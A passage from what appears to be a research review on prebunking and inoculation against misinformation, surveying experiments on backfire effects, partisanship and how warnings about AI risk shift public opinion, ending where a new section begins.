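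Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend teaching the techniques of misinformation because these largely stay the same while the content keeps changing. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear, and found that the strategies combined in similar ways across 15 languages.

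They then taught these strategies to some of the 749 Americans in an experiment and reminded them that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Participants rated true and false claims on a seven-point scale. The briefing widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on unfamiliar subjects but only 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. The average gain over all claims, 0.23 points, was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that the lesson can help with claims that nobody has yet refuted, which are common in news about AI. Participants rated the claims after a single briefing, so the result does not show that the lesson lasts.

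Technique-based inoculation probably holds up better as AI changes, but people may forget it sooner than fact-based inoculation. Going out of date seems the bigger problem for a campaign lasting years, because the campaign can repeat a forgotten lesson but has to replace one that has become false. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects, as nobody appears to have compared the two kinds on claims about AI over any length of time.

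Teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques is not enough by itself, however. In experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, playing Bad News lowered people's trust in misleading posts that used the techniques it teaches (d = 0.37), but had a much smaller effect on trust in false headlines that used none of them (d = 0.10). A calm, well-written article with a wrong figure still needs a factual answer. Campaigners can make such answers last longer by relying on dated events, such as who signed a particular open letter and when, and avoiding statements about what the latest systems can do.

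## Backfire, side effects and political party

An inoculation that people remember for months can do harm for that long if it has the wrong effect. Researchers use "backfire" for several such effects, which have different causes. An inoculation could strengthen belief in a false claim by repeating it, irritate people so much that they reject the message, or make them distrust sound information as well as misleading information. It could also succeed in building resistance, but to a true claim.

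There is good evidence that repetition rarely does harm. There is much less evidence about resistance to true claims, which few researchers have tested.

### Repeating a false claim

An advance refutation has to state the claim it answers, and some readers will not have heard that claim before. Since repetition makes claims seem truer, the refutation could spread the belief it is meant to prevent. In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Mitchell Linegar, a political scientist who develops prebunks about elections, says it is difficult to explain a false claim clearly without making it persuasive.

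Much of the concern about backfire comes from research on debunking. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction had made some conservatives more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Other researchers have struggled to find such effects. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found none across 52 issues and more than 10,000 participants, and Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found none in three large survey experiments. Nyhan has also questioned how common they are. In *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, a review of nine interventions, Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024) note that both prebunking and debunking have reduced false beliefs about climate change and public health.

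The best evidence on prebunks themselves comes from Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*. In August 2024, they randomly assigned 4,293 registered American voters to one of five rumours about elections, for example that hackers had broken into the voting system. Some participants read an AI-written prebunk of their rumour, while others read an article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. Before and after reading, participants rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the rumour was true.

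Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among participants who did not get a prebunk, and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who did. The difference of about half a point corresponds to an effect size of 0.23. The inoculated participants saw the rumour twice, in the prebunk and in the article, but ended up no more convinced of it than at the start.

Nobody in this experiment read the prebunk without the article, so the experiment cannot directly show how a prebunk affects someone who would otherwise never have heard the rumour. But if reading both did not raise belief in the rumour, reading the prebunk alone probably would not either.

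The results also differed from rumour to rumour. An article about fraud in voter registration lists raised belief by 1.01 points among people without a prebunk and by only 0.05 points among people with one. After an article about "blue shift", in which vote totals move towards the Democrats as officials count later ballots, belief fell slightly even without a prebunk, and the prebunk made no difference. Refuting such a claim gives it publicity without any benefit, so communicators should check that a claim persuades people before they refute it. An obscure theory about AI that a few accounts repeat is a poor target for refutation, even if it is false.

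### Reactance

The work Compton reviewed suggests that strong forewarnings lead to more reactance, or resistance to pressure, than mild ones. It is less clear that prebunks cause more reactance than other messages. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites research on health campaigns in which intervening before or after a message had similar effects on reactance.

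Inoculation can even reduce reactance. Adam Richards and John Banas warned people that some health messages might make them feel their freedom was under threat, and those people then reacted less strongly to the messages. A campaign about AI risk could borrow the idea by admitting at the start that its message may sound like an attempt to frighten people and inviting them to check the evidence.

In the election experiment, Republicans had the most reason to resent the prebunks because they were the most likely to believe the rumours. Linegar and colleagues found no group in which the prebunks strengthened false beliefs. But they measured beliefs, and a message may annoy readers without changing their minds about its subject. Participants in a paid survey also tend to read to the end, whereas an irritated person on social media can scroll past the message and ignore the sender next time. Experiments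 therefore probably underestimate how much reactance would harm a campaign.

### Losing trust in sound information

The dispute over inoculation games was partly about whether they make players suspicious of everything. The same question applies to fact-checks, media literacy advice and news stories about misinformation, which reach far more people. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested all three on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

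Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The researchers tried two versions of each intervention, one resembling current practice and one they hoped would do less damage. The table gives estimated differences from a control group. A dash means the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Posts | Belief in false claims, United States | Doubt about true claims, United States | Doubt about true claims, Poland |
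|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | – |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | – | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| News about misinformation, saying that it is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | +0.14 |

Most of the posts made people doubt true claims in at least one country, and the improved versions did no better than the originals. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. Trust in institutions such as the media and science mostly stayed the same. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, including the good ones, had disappeared.

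Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of what people read is false. For the fact-check that stresses who made the claim, the benefit is about 0.352 × p and the harm about 0.106 × (1 − p), where p is the share of false claims among everything a person reads. They are equal when p = 0.106 / (0.352 + 0.106) = 0.23, so this fact-check does more good than harm only if over 23% of the claims are false. For ordinary news stories about misinformation, the threshold is 47%. Both thresholds assume that doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one. Hoes and colleagues argue that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. If so, the harm could easily exceed the benefit.

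None of these posts was an inoculation, though the tips for spotting fake news come closest to technique-based inoculation. The tips did not measurably increase doubt about true claims in any of the three countries, but they did not improve discernment either. Only the two fact-checks improved discernment, and they did so only in the United States.

Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest (2025), in *Does protection come at a cost?*, tested inoculation itself. They drew real headlines at random from a larger collection so that the result would not depend on their own choices. Inoculated people rated fake news as less accurate, but not less trustworthy. Inoculation did not change how accurate they rated true news or make them more cynical. The researchers conclude that side effects are unlikely, but that inoculation may also be less effective than people have assumed.

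Two further studies help to explain why inoculation did not make people doubt true news. Fake headlines contained more manipulation strategies than true ones, and inoculation worked better on headlines that used more of them. So people who learn to notice manipulation will not doubt accurate news as long as it is less manipulative than fake news.

That condition may not hold for AI risk, where accurate warnings can be as frightening as invented ones. Before running a campaign, researchers could randomly sample accurate and inaccurate statements about AI and count the manipulation techniques in each. If the accurate statements used nearly as many, the training would probably reduce trust in them too.

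### Discrediting a source in advance

A communicator can also warn people about a source instead of a claim or a technique. Spearing and colleagues tested warnings about AI-generated text in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements about the economy and their trust in AI-generated content.

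Some people first read a passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes invent facts. In the first experiment, the passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article still influenced their views on the economy just as much. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes also had no measurable effect.

The second experiment used a longer passage and added a debunk, which some participants read after the article. The debunk said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of trickle-down economics. It reduced the article's influence (d = 0.36). The warning about AI had a smaller effect (0.25) that could have been chance, as could the difference between the two methods. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment would often miss an effect as small as the warning's. Only the group that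 received both the warning and the debunk was not detectably different from people who had never read the misleading article.

The likely explanation is that participants knew the source was unreliable but did not know enough economics to see which arguments were wrong. Campaigners on AI risk face the same problem, because the easiest prebunk to write is an attack on a source. An example is "AI companies will tell you that everything is under control, but they profit from saying so", which is short and probably true of some companies. By analogy with these experiments, this message would lower trust in the companies without helping anyone answer their arguments. It could also lead people to dismiss sound information from the companies, such as a report that one of their own models behaved dangerously in a test.

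Labels can do similar damage. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate when the headlines were labeled AI-generated, whether or not they were true.

### Resistance to the truth

Inoculation could also work as intended against a true claim. McGuire's experiments showed that a refutation does not have to be accurate to work, so a skilled communicator could inoculate people against a well-founded warning.

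Experiments seldom test whether prebunking leads people to reject true claims, because they rarely include true claims of the kind the audience has learned to resist. Linegar and colleagues report that their prebunks increased people's confidence in true facts about elections, but those facts support the prebunk's case. A harder test would be whether people believe a true report that an election office miscounted some ballots.

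A later experiment by the same team shows why the test is needed. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,432 registered voters in the days before the 2024 election. Each participant was assigned to one of two topics, errors in voter lists or illegal voting by non-citizens. The prebunks lowered belief in the rumours they covered by 0.32 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and belief in rumours about the other topic by 0.48 points.

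The researchers see this as evidence of broader resistance to misinformation, but participants may instead have become more inclined to dismiss bad news about elections. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants did not rate any true reports of problems.

Meta-inoculation is a deliberate form of this effect, in which an opponent warns people about a sound inoculation before they receive it. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested it in a 2013 experiment with a film promoting the conspiracy theory that the American government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. They inoculated some people with facts and others by explaining the film's faulty logic. Both inoculations built resistance to the film, and the facts worked better. Inoculation protected people less when the researchers had warned them about it beforehand.

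In the debate about AI, people on either side could do this to the other. A group that worries about extinction might warn people that they will hear that only cranks believe in the danger. An opponent could warn them first, "Activists will tell you that anyone who disagrees with them is a shill. It is a trick to stop you listening." The second message has the form of a legitimate inoculation, and readers who do not know the subject cannot tell which side is misleading them. Both messages also encourage people to discount what they hear next, so an audience that received several of each might come to distrust everyone. No experiment appears to have tested such an exchange.

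Producing these messages now takes little work. Linegar's team refined their instructions to the AI model on a single rumour and then used them for four others without further editing. They found no sign that the unedited prebunks worked less well, though the test was indirect because it compared prebunks of different rumours. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that the team still considers human experts essential for developing the instructions. The researchers also supplied the accurate election facts that the model relied on. People who gave a model false or selective facts might get a prebunk that looked just as good.

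A campaign can reduce its exposure to meta-inoculation by making its refutations easy to check. If an opponent calls a prebunk a trick, a reader who looks up the open letter mentioned in the prebunk and finds the names on it has some reason to doubt the opponent. This is an inference, but it fits Banas and Miller's experiment, in which facts worked better than logic.

### Election rumours by party

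Elections are a hard test of whether inoculation works for both parties, because Republicans and Democrats disagree strongly about electoral fraud. The table shows how much the Breitbart articles shifted the views of people in Linegar and colleagues' first experiment who had not read a prebunk.

| Party | Belief before the article | Belief after the article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.60 | 3.30 | +0.70 |
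| Independents | 4.76 | 5.09 | +0.33 |
| Republicans | 7.26 | 7.51 | +0.25 |

Democrats were the least likely to believe the rumours, and their belief rose the most. Republicans' belief had less room to rise, and many had probably heard the arguments already. In all three party groups, people who received a prebunk believed the rumours less than the matching control group did, and the differences between parties were small enough to be chance. Among Democrats, belief rose by only 0.15 points after a prebunk, which prevented about four-fifths of the increase seen without one.

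Among Republicans, the article added only a quarter of a point to belief in the rumour, so the prebunk could have a larger effect only by weakening a belief they already held, which is closer to therapeutic inoculation than to protection. An average effect of half a point would also leave Republicans, who start at 7.3, close to 7, and most of them would presumably still think the rumour was more likely true than false.

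About 82% of the participants answered a second survey, which began a week after the first one ended. The prebunks still reduced belief in the rumours, though by less than before. Their effect on confidence that officials would count the votes accurately did not last. Just after reading, confidence had fallen less with a prebunk (from 6.69 to 6.52) than without one (from 6.62 to 6.25). The 2024 preprint describes this as an increase in confidence, which is misleading because confidence fell in both groups.

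The team published a revised version of the study in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, more accurately describes the result as a modest offsetting of declines. It also reports that the effect on rumours weakened within a week and that there was no partisan backlash. Caltech says the protection of confidence in elections was still measurable after a week, but according to the preprint, only the reduction in belief in the rumours lasted.

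The second experiment confirmed the main result and showed that the effect was small compared with that of ordinary politics. Most participants talked to a chatbot instead of reading an article, but the cheaper articles seemed to work about as well. Right after the prebunk, participants in each party believed the rumours less than the control group did. Belief was still 0.20 points lower overall in a follow-up survey the week after the election, but by then the estimates for each party were too imprecise to compare.

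The prebunk also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points on average and about 0.25 points among Republicans. After Donald Trump won, the gap in confidence between Republicans and other voters shifted by roughly a point, about four times the prebunk's effect on Republicans, and the prebunk no longer made a clear difference to anyone's confidence in the count. Supporters of a winning party usually become more confident that the count was fair, which researchers call the winner effect.

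### How party changes an effect

The election experiments found little evidence that messages affected supporters of different parties differently, but they would have missed all but large differences. Suppose a prebunk has an effect of 0.23 among Democrats and half that among Republicans. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 9,500 people, or roughly 2,400 in each of four groups (inoculated and control, for both parties). Linegar's first experiment had fewer than half as many, including independents. The researchers had planned to look for differences between groups of participants but had not specified party in advance.

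A prebunk can have the same effect on each party and still leave the parties in very different positions. In the following invented example, beliefs in each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and a prebunk lowers everyone's belief by half a point. The average beliefs before the prebunk are close to those in the second election experiment.

| Party | Average before | Share above the midpoint before | Share above the midpoint after |
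|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.5 | 16% | 12% |
| Independents | 4.4 | 41% | 33% |
| Republicans | 7.0 | 79% | 73% |

A report that this prebunk worked equally well across the political spectrum would be accurate, but almost three-quarters of Republicans would still lean towards believing the rumour, and the gap between the parties would hardly have changed. A campaign that needs support from both parties should therefore consider each group's final beliefs as well as how much they changed.

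Party can also determine which claims people are willing to doubt. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment by Kreps and others on a disclaimer that an article might contain misleading or AI-generated content. Among Democrats, it made a story that suited their politics less credible but did not affect a story that went against them. Among Republicans, the pattern was the reverse. Averaging the results over both parties and both stories could easily make it seem that the disclaimer had the same modest effect on everyone.

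A disclaimer is much weaker than a full inoculation, so this result may not carry over. In the climate experiments described earlier, inoculations helped supporters of both parties, and in one case they stopped a misleading petition from dividing people by their economic views. The research on inoculation gives no strong reason to expect it to fail with either party, as long as the message does not seem aligned with the other party.

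### Who could deliver a prebunk about AI

Views on AI risk are much less divided by party than views on electoral fraud. Most people in both parties are already concerned about AI, which suits inoculation because the method protects existing beliefs. The parties could still move apart, especially if their leaders take opposite sides.

Trust in the messenger is a bigger problem. Linegar's team varied the message but not the messenger, so their results cannot show what happens when a distrusted person or organisation delivers the same text. Their facts came from a web page, no longer available, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps protect election systems. A campaign about AI would also need a source that people in both parties accept, and depending on one government office would be risky. Company leaders know a great deal about the technology,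 but most Americans don't trust them.

A claim can be associated with a party, as with President Trump's argument that slowing down AI development would help China. Republicans could see a message that prebunks this argument as an attack on their president, even if its reasoning is sound. Democrats might accept the same message only because it opposes him. Communicators can lower this risk by leaving politicians out of their examples, as the makers of the prebunking videos did when they used film scenes and jokes.

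It may also help if people from both parties deliver the same refutation, but campaigners should test this before relying on it. An experiment could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to hear an identical prebunk from different messengers, such as a Republican governor, a Democratic governor, an AI researcher or a company executive, with a control group from each party. It should measure trust in the messenger as well as beliefs about AI. It should also include some accurate statements that the prebunk's author would prefer people not to hear. Otherwise, a messenger who made people dismiss everything from the other party would appear the most effective.

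## What messages about AI risk have done to opinion

Several teams have tested how warnings about AI change people's views, but they measured only persuasion, the immediate effect of a message. An inoculation experiment would also measure whether the new view survives when someone later argues against it. A message can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as McGuire's supportive arguments did. No published experiment appears to have inoculated people on AI risk itself.

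### The nearest relatives

The closest test so far is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their views on a political issue. The issue was housing policy in the first experiment and one of 15 topics from a long-running election survey in the second. Some participants first read a warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

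On average, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, but that figure depends on the method of averaging. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points and the warning reduced this by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no measurable difference.

Some of those 8 points may not be persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to drift towards the middle when they answer again. A warning cannot prevent that drift, so both percentages may understate how much persuasion it blocked.

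Orchinik and Rand's warning did not measurably lower trust in AI. The passage that Spearing and colleagues tested did lower trust, but it did not reduce the misleading article's influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned an intention to persuade, which may explain the difference.

The warning was a forewarning that didn't refute any arguments in advance. The experiments covered disputed political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't show whether the warning would also make people resist accurate claims.

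Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes inoculation as a way to teach AI literacy. Students would experience manageable AI failures, such as invented references or flattery, and learn when to trust the output. Komissarov describes the idea as untested for AI and supports it only with informal observations from teaching. The proposal aims to protect people from misleading AI output, which is a different task from protecting them from misleading claims about how dangerous AI is.

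### Before and after a warning

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites early research that found most ways of communicating AI risk were effective and not counterproductive. It also repeats that research's advice to mention credible people who have spoken about the danger, such as Stephen Hawking.

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

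The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.) The largest rise followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of halting the development of advanced AI.

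The group suggests that items from trusted outlets work better. The evidence is mixed, because a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as an article in *The Economist*, although far fewer people trusted Fox. The surveys used one or two items per outlet and 50 people per item, so they cannot separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of the content.

None of these surveys had a control group. People answered the same question twice within minutes, with an obviously alarming message in between, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have changed their number because they had thought about the question for longer.

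A pilot by Noah Wilson provides even weaker evidence. After reading one of four short texts, 100 people rated how much it had changed their views, and 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. The pilot did not measure their views beforehand, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. People are bad at judging how much a text has just changed their minds, particularly if they know its author.

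Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

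| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up. More likely, the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people.

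Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. McGuire would have expected that confidence to be fragile if they had heard no objections. They did hear some, so the format partly resembled an advance refutation. But the second survey came right after the event, before anyone had tried to talk them out of their new estimates.

People who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Even before it began, 93% of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this selection bias and the possibility that attendees felt pressure to report a higher risk after the talk. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

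In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes people's opinions. It made little or no difference among the 718 people who read otherwise neutral articles. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. After a reading test, 97 people remained in this "Doomsday" condition.

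These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, where 1 would favour neither. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles about catastrophe changed views about humans losing control of AI, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of 97.

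The result on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because the questions before and after reading were different. If the second set was more likely to draw doubtful answers, people would seem to have lost confidence without changing their minds. Hou and colleagues could have checked for this using the groups that read neutral articles, but they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the ones those readers gave before reading. The question about AI's effect on society avoids this problem because it was the same both times.

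### Comparisons with a control group

Three larger experiments included people who read no persuasive message, which makes them better evidence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

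Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The experiments mainly tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from harms AI already causes. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated those harms as somewhat less serious but also somewhat more likely, and neither change was clear after correction for multiple tests. In the third, neither rating changed noticeably. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

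Researchers can check the claim that "talk of extinction distracts people from real harms", which they cannot do for most claims about extinction. A communicator could therefore use this result in a prebunk, by stating the claim in weak form and answering it with these experiments. The answer would have to be modest, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worried about after reading headlines, not whether journalists or politicians neglect present harms when they talk about extinction.

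Longer articles have had larger effects. Hou and colleagues chose frightening articles for their Doomsday condition partly because an earlier survey experiment suggested that such messages change opinion. In that experiment, run in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans, everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some also read an invented news article of just over 400 words on either its benefits or its risks.

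On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by only 0.24 points and did not change support for regulation. The risk article also lowered people's confidence that science solves problems by 0.22 points. Campaigners who rely on scientists to warn about AI may therefore weaken those scientists' authority.

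The comparison with the control group is less reliable because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the article groups were therefore probably more attentive than the control group. Both article groups faced the same rule, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem, and their support for developing AI still differed by about 0.9 points.

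The tone of a warning also affects how people respond. Johanna's master's project at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles about catastrophic risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it the most, but its lead over the other two could have been due to chance.

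Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset the effect of fear. A campaign that later has to defend its warnings against criticism might care more about their credibility than about how much they initially shift opinion. Johanna urges caution about the findings because the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The project also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have influenced the results.

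Messages can also move opinion in favour of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, based on the gateway belief model, in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI.

### Objections without answers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accidentally tested what happens when people read objections without the answers. Its study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

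In the first round, a list of unanswered counterarguments followed each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers, who had expected the arguments to raise estimates, then removed the counterarguments. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

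If scores had moved up and down purely by chance, a split of 21 to 7 or wider would occur only about once in 80 tries, so the fall in the first round was probably real. The cause is much less certain, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. It compared separate rounds, and the first had only 40 participants.

The rounds may also have differed in other ways. In the first, 70% of people changed their estimate, compared with 35% in the largest. Counterarguments might make people reconsider, but AI Impacts also found that the way people entered their answers greatly affected how often they changed their estimates. People using a slider, for example, did so much more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

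One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top in how compelling people found it. The argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising estimates. The control's overall results were similar to those of the real arguments, so some of the change in estimates after the real arguments is probably noise. People's ratings of how compelling an argument is also seem to be a poor guide to its effect.

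The first round suggests that an inoculation campaign should not mention objections unless it answers them. But the lower estimates may also have been reasonable. A good counterargument should make readers less worried, and the poll cannot show whether a counterargument was good or misleading.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would turn the poll into something close to an inoculation. Nobody appears to have tried it. Even with the replies, pollsters would have to challenge the belief later to learn whether people had become more resistant.

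### Ranking messages against each other

Campaigners often choose messages by asking people to compare them. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI issues.

Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Each message came up three or four times per participant. In this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least. The purpose was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

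Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. Extinction was last or second-last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also favoured starting with present problems.

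Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations, and its results are just as consistent with a simpler one, that people in October 2025 found extinction from AI unlikely.

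A forced choice between messages cannot show whether any of them changes people's beliefs. If messages about jobs, children and extinction raised the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12, 11 and 10 points, extinction would rank last despite working almost as well as the others. If the effects were +2, 0 and −8 points, the ranking would be the same, but the extinction message would make people less willing to sign. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a control group that sees no message.

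The choice also reflects what people find compelling, which may be a poor guide to what they do. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had three messages, so a single message could also strongly affect a theme's average. One about an AI therapist who left someone doubting what was real pulled the mental health average well below the scores of the other two messages. A badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's average in the same way, although the low scores across most groups suggest a wider problem.

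Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. This comparison has no control either, but it suggests news of particular harms may do more than campaign messages to make people look into regulation. The ranking and the search data predate the 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents, which gave some concrete examples of the more extreme dangers.

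### Comparing the designs

The table sets out what each study measured and what it compared. None of them checked people's opinions again days or weeks later.

| Study | People | Control group | Main outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | None | Estimated chance of extinction | Before and after |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | None | Estimated chance of extinction, concern | Before and after |
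| Wilson | 100 | None | People's own rating of how they had changed | After only |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | Argument about music | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Before and after |
| Survey experiment, May 2024 | 3,165 | Definition of AI only | Support for AI development and regulation | After only |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No headlines | Ratings of catastrophe and present harms | After only |
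| Johanna | 1,200 | Yes | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause | After only |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | None | Choice of most and least compelling message | Once, during the ranking |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Before and after |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday condition | 97 | None used in the analysis | Views on AI's effects, testing and control | Before and after |

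The three experiments with a control group that saw no argument all found that a warning can make people see AI as more dangerous, at least for a few minutes. Because these experiments assigned participants at random, measuring opinions only afterwards is not a weakness. Studies without a control group usually also found that people saw AI as more dangerous after a warning, but they can't show how much of the change came from the message.

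A modest extension of these designs could test inoculation. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a sound argument about AI risk, the same argument with an unanswered objection, the argument with the objection and an answer, or an unrelated text. A month later, everyone would read a misleading article that dismisses the danger. Measuring beliefs before and after that article would show which group's beliefs changed least.

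The experiment would need about 400 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. If 60% dropped out over the month, as in the longest video experiment by Maertens and colleagues, it would have to start with about 1,000 per group, or 4,000 in total. Recruiting that many people is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment.

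## Prebunking claims about a danger that has not yet happened

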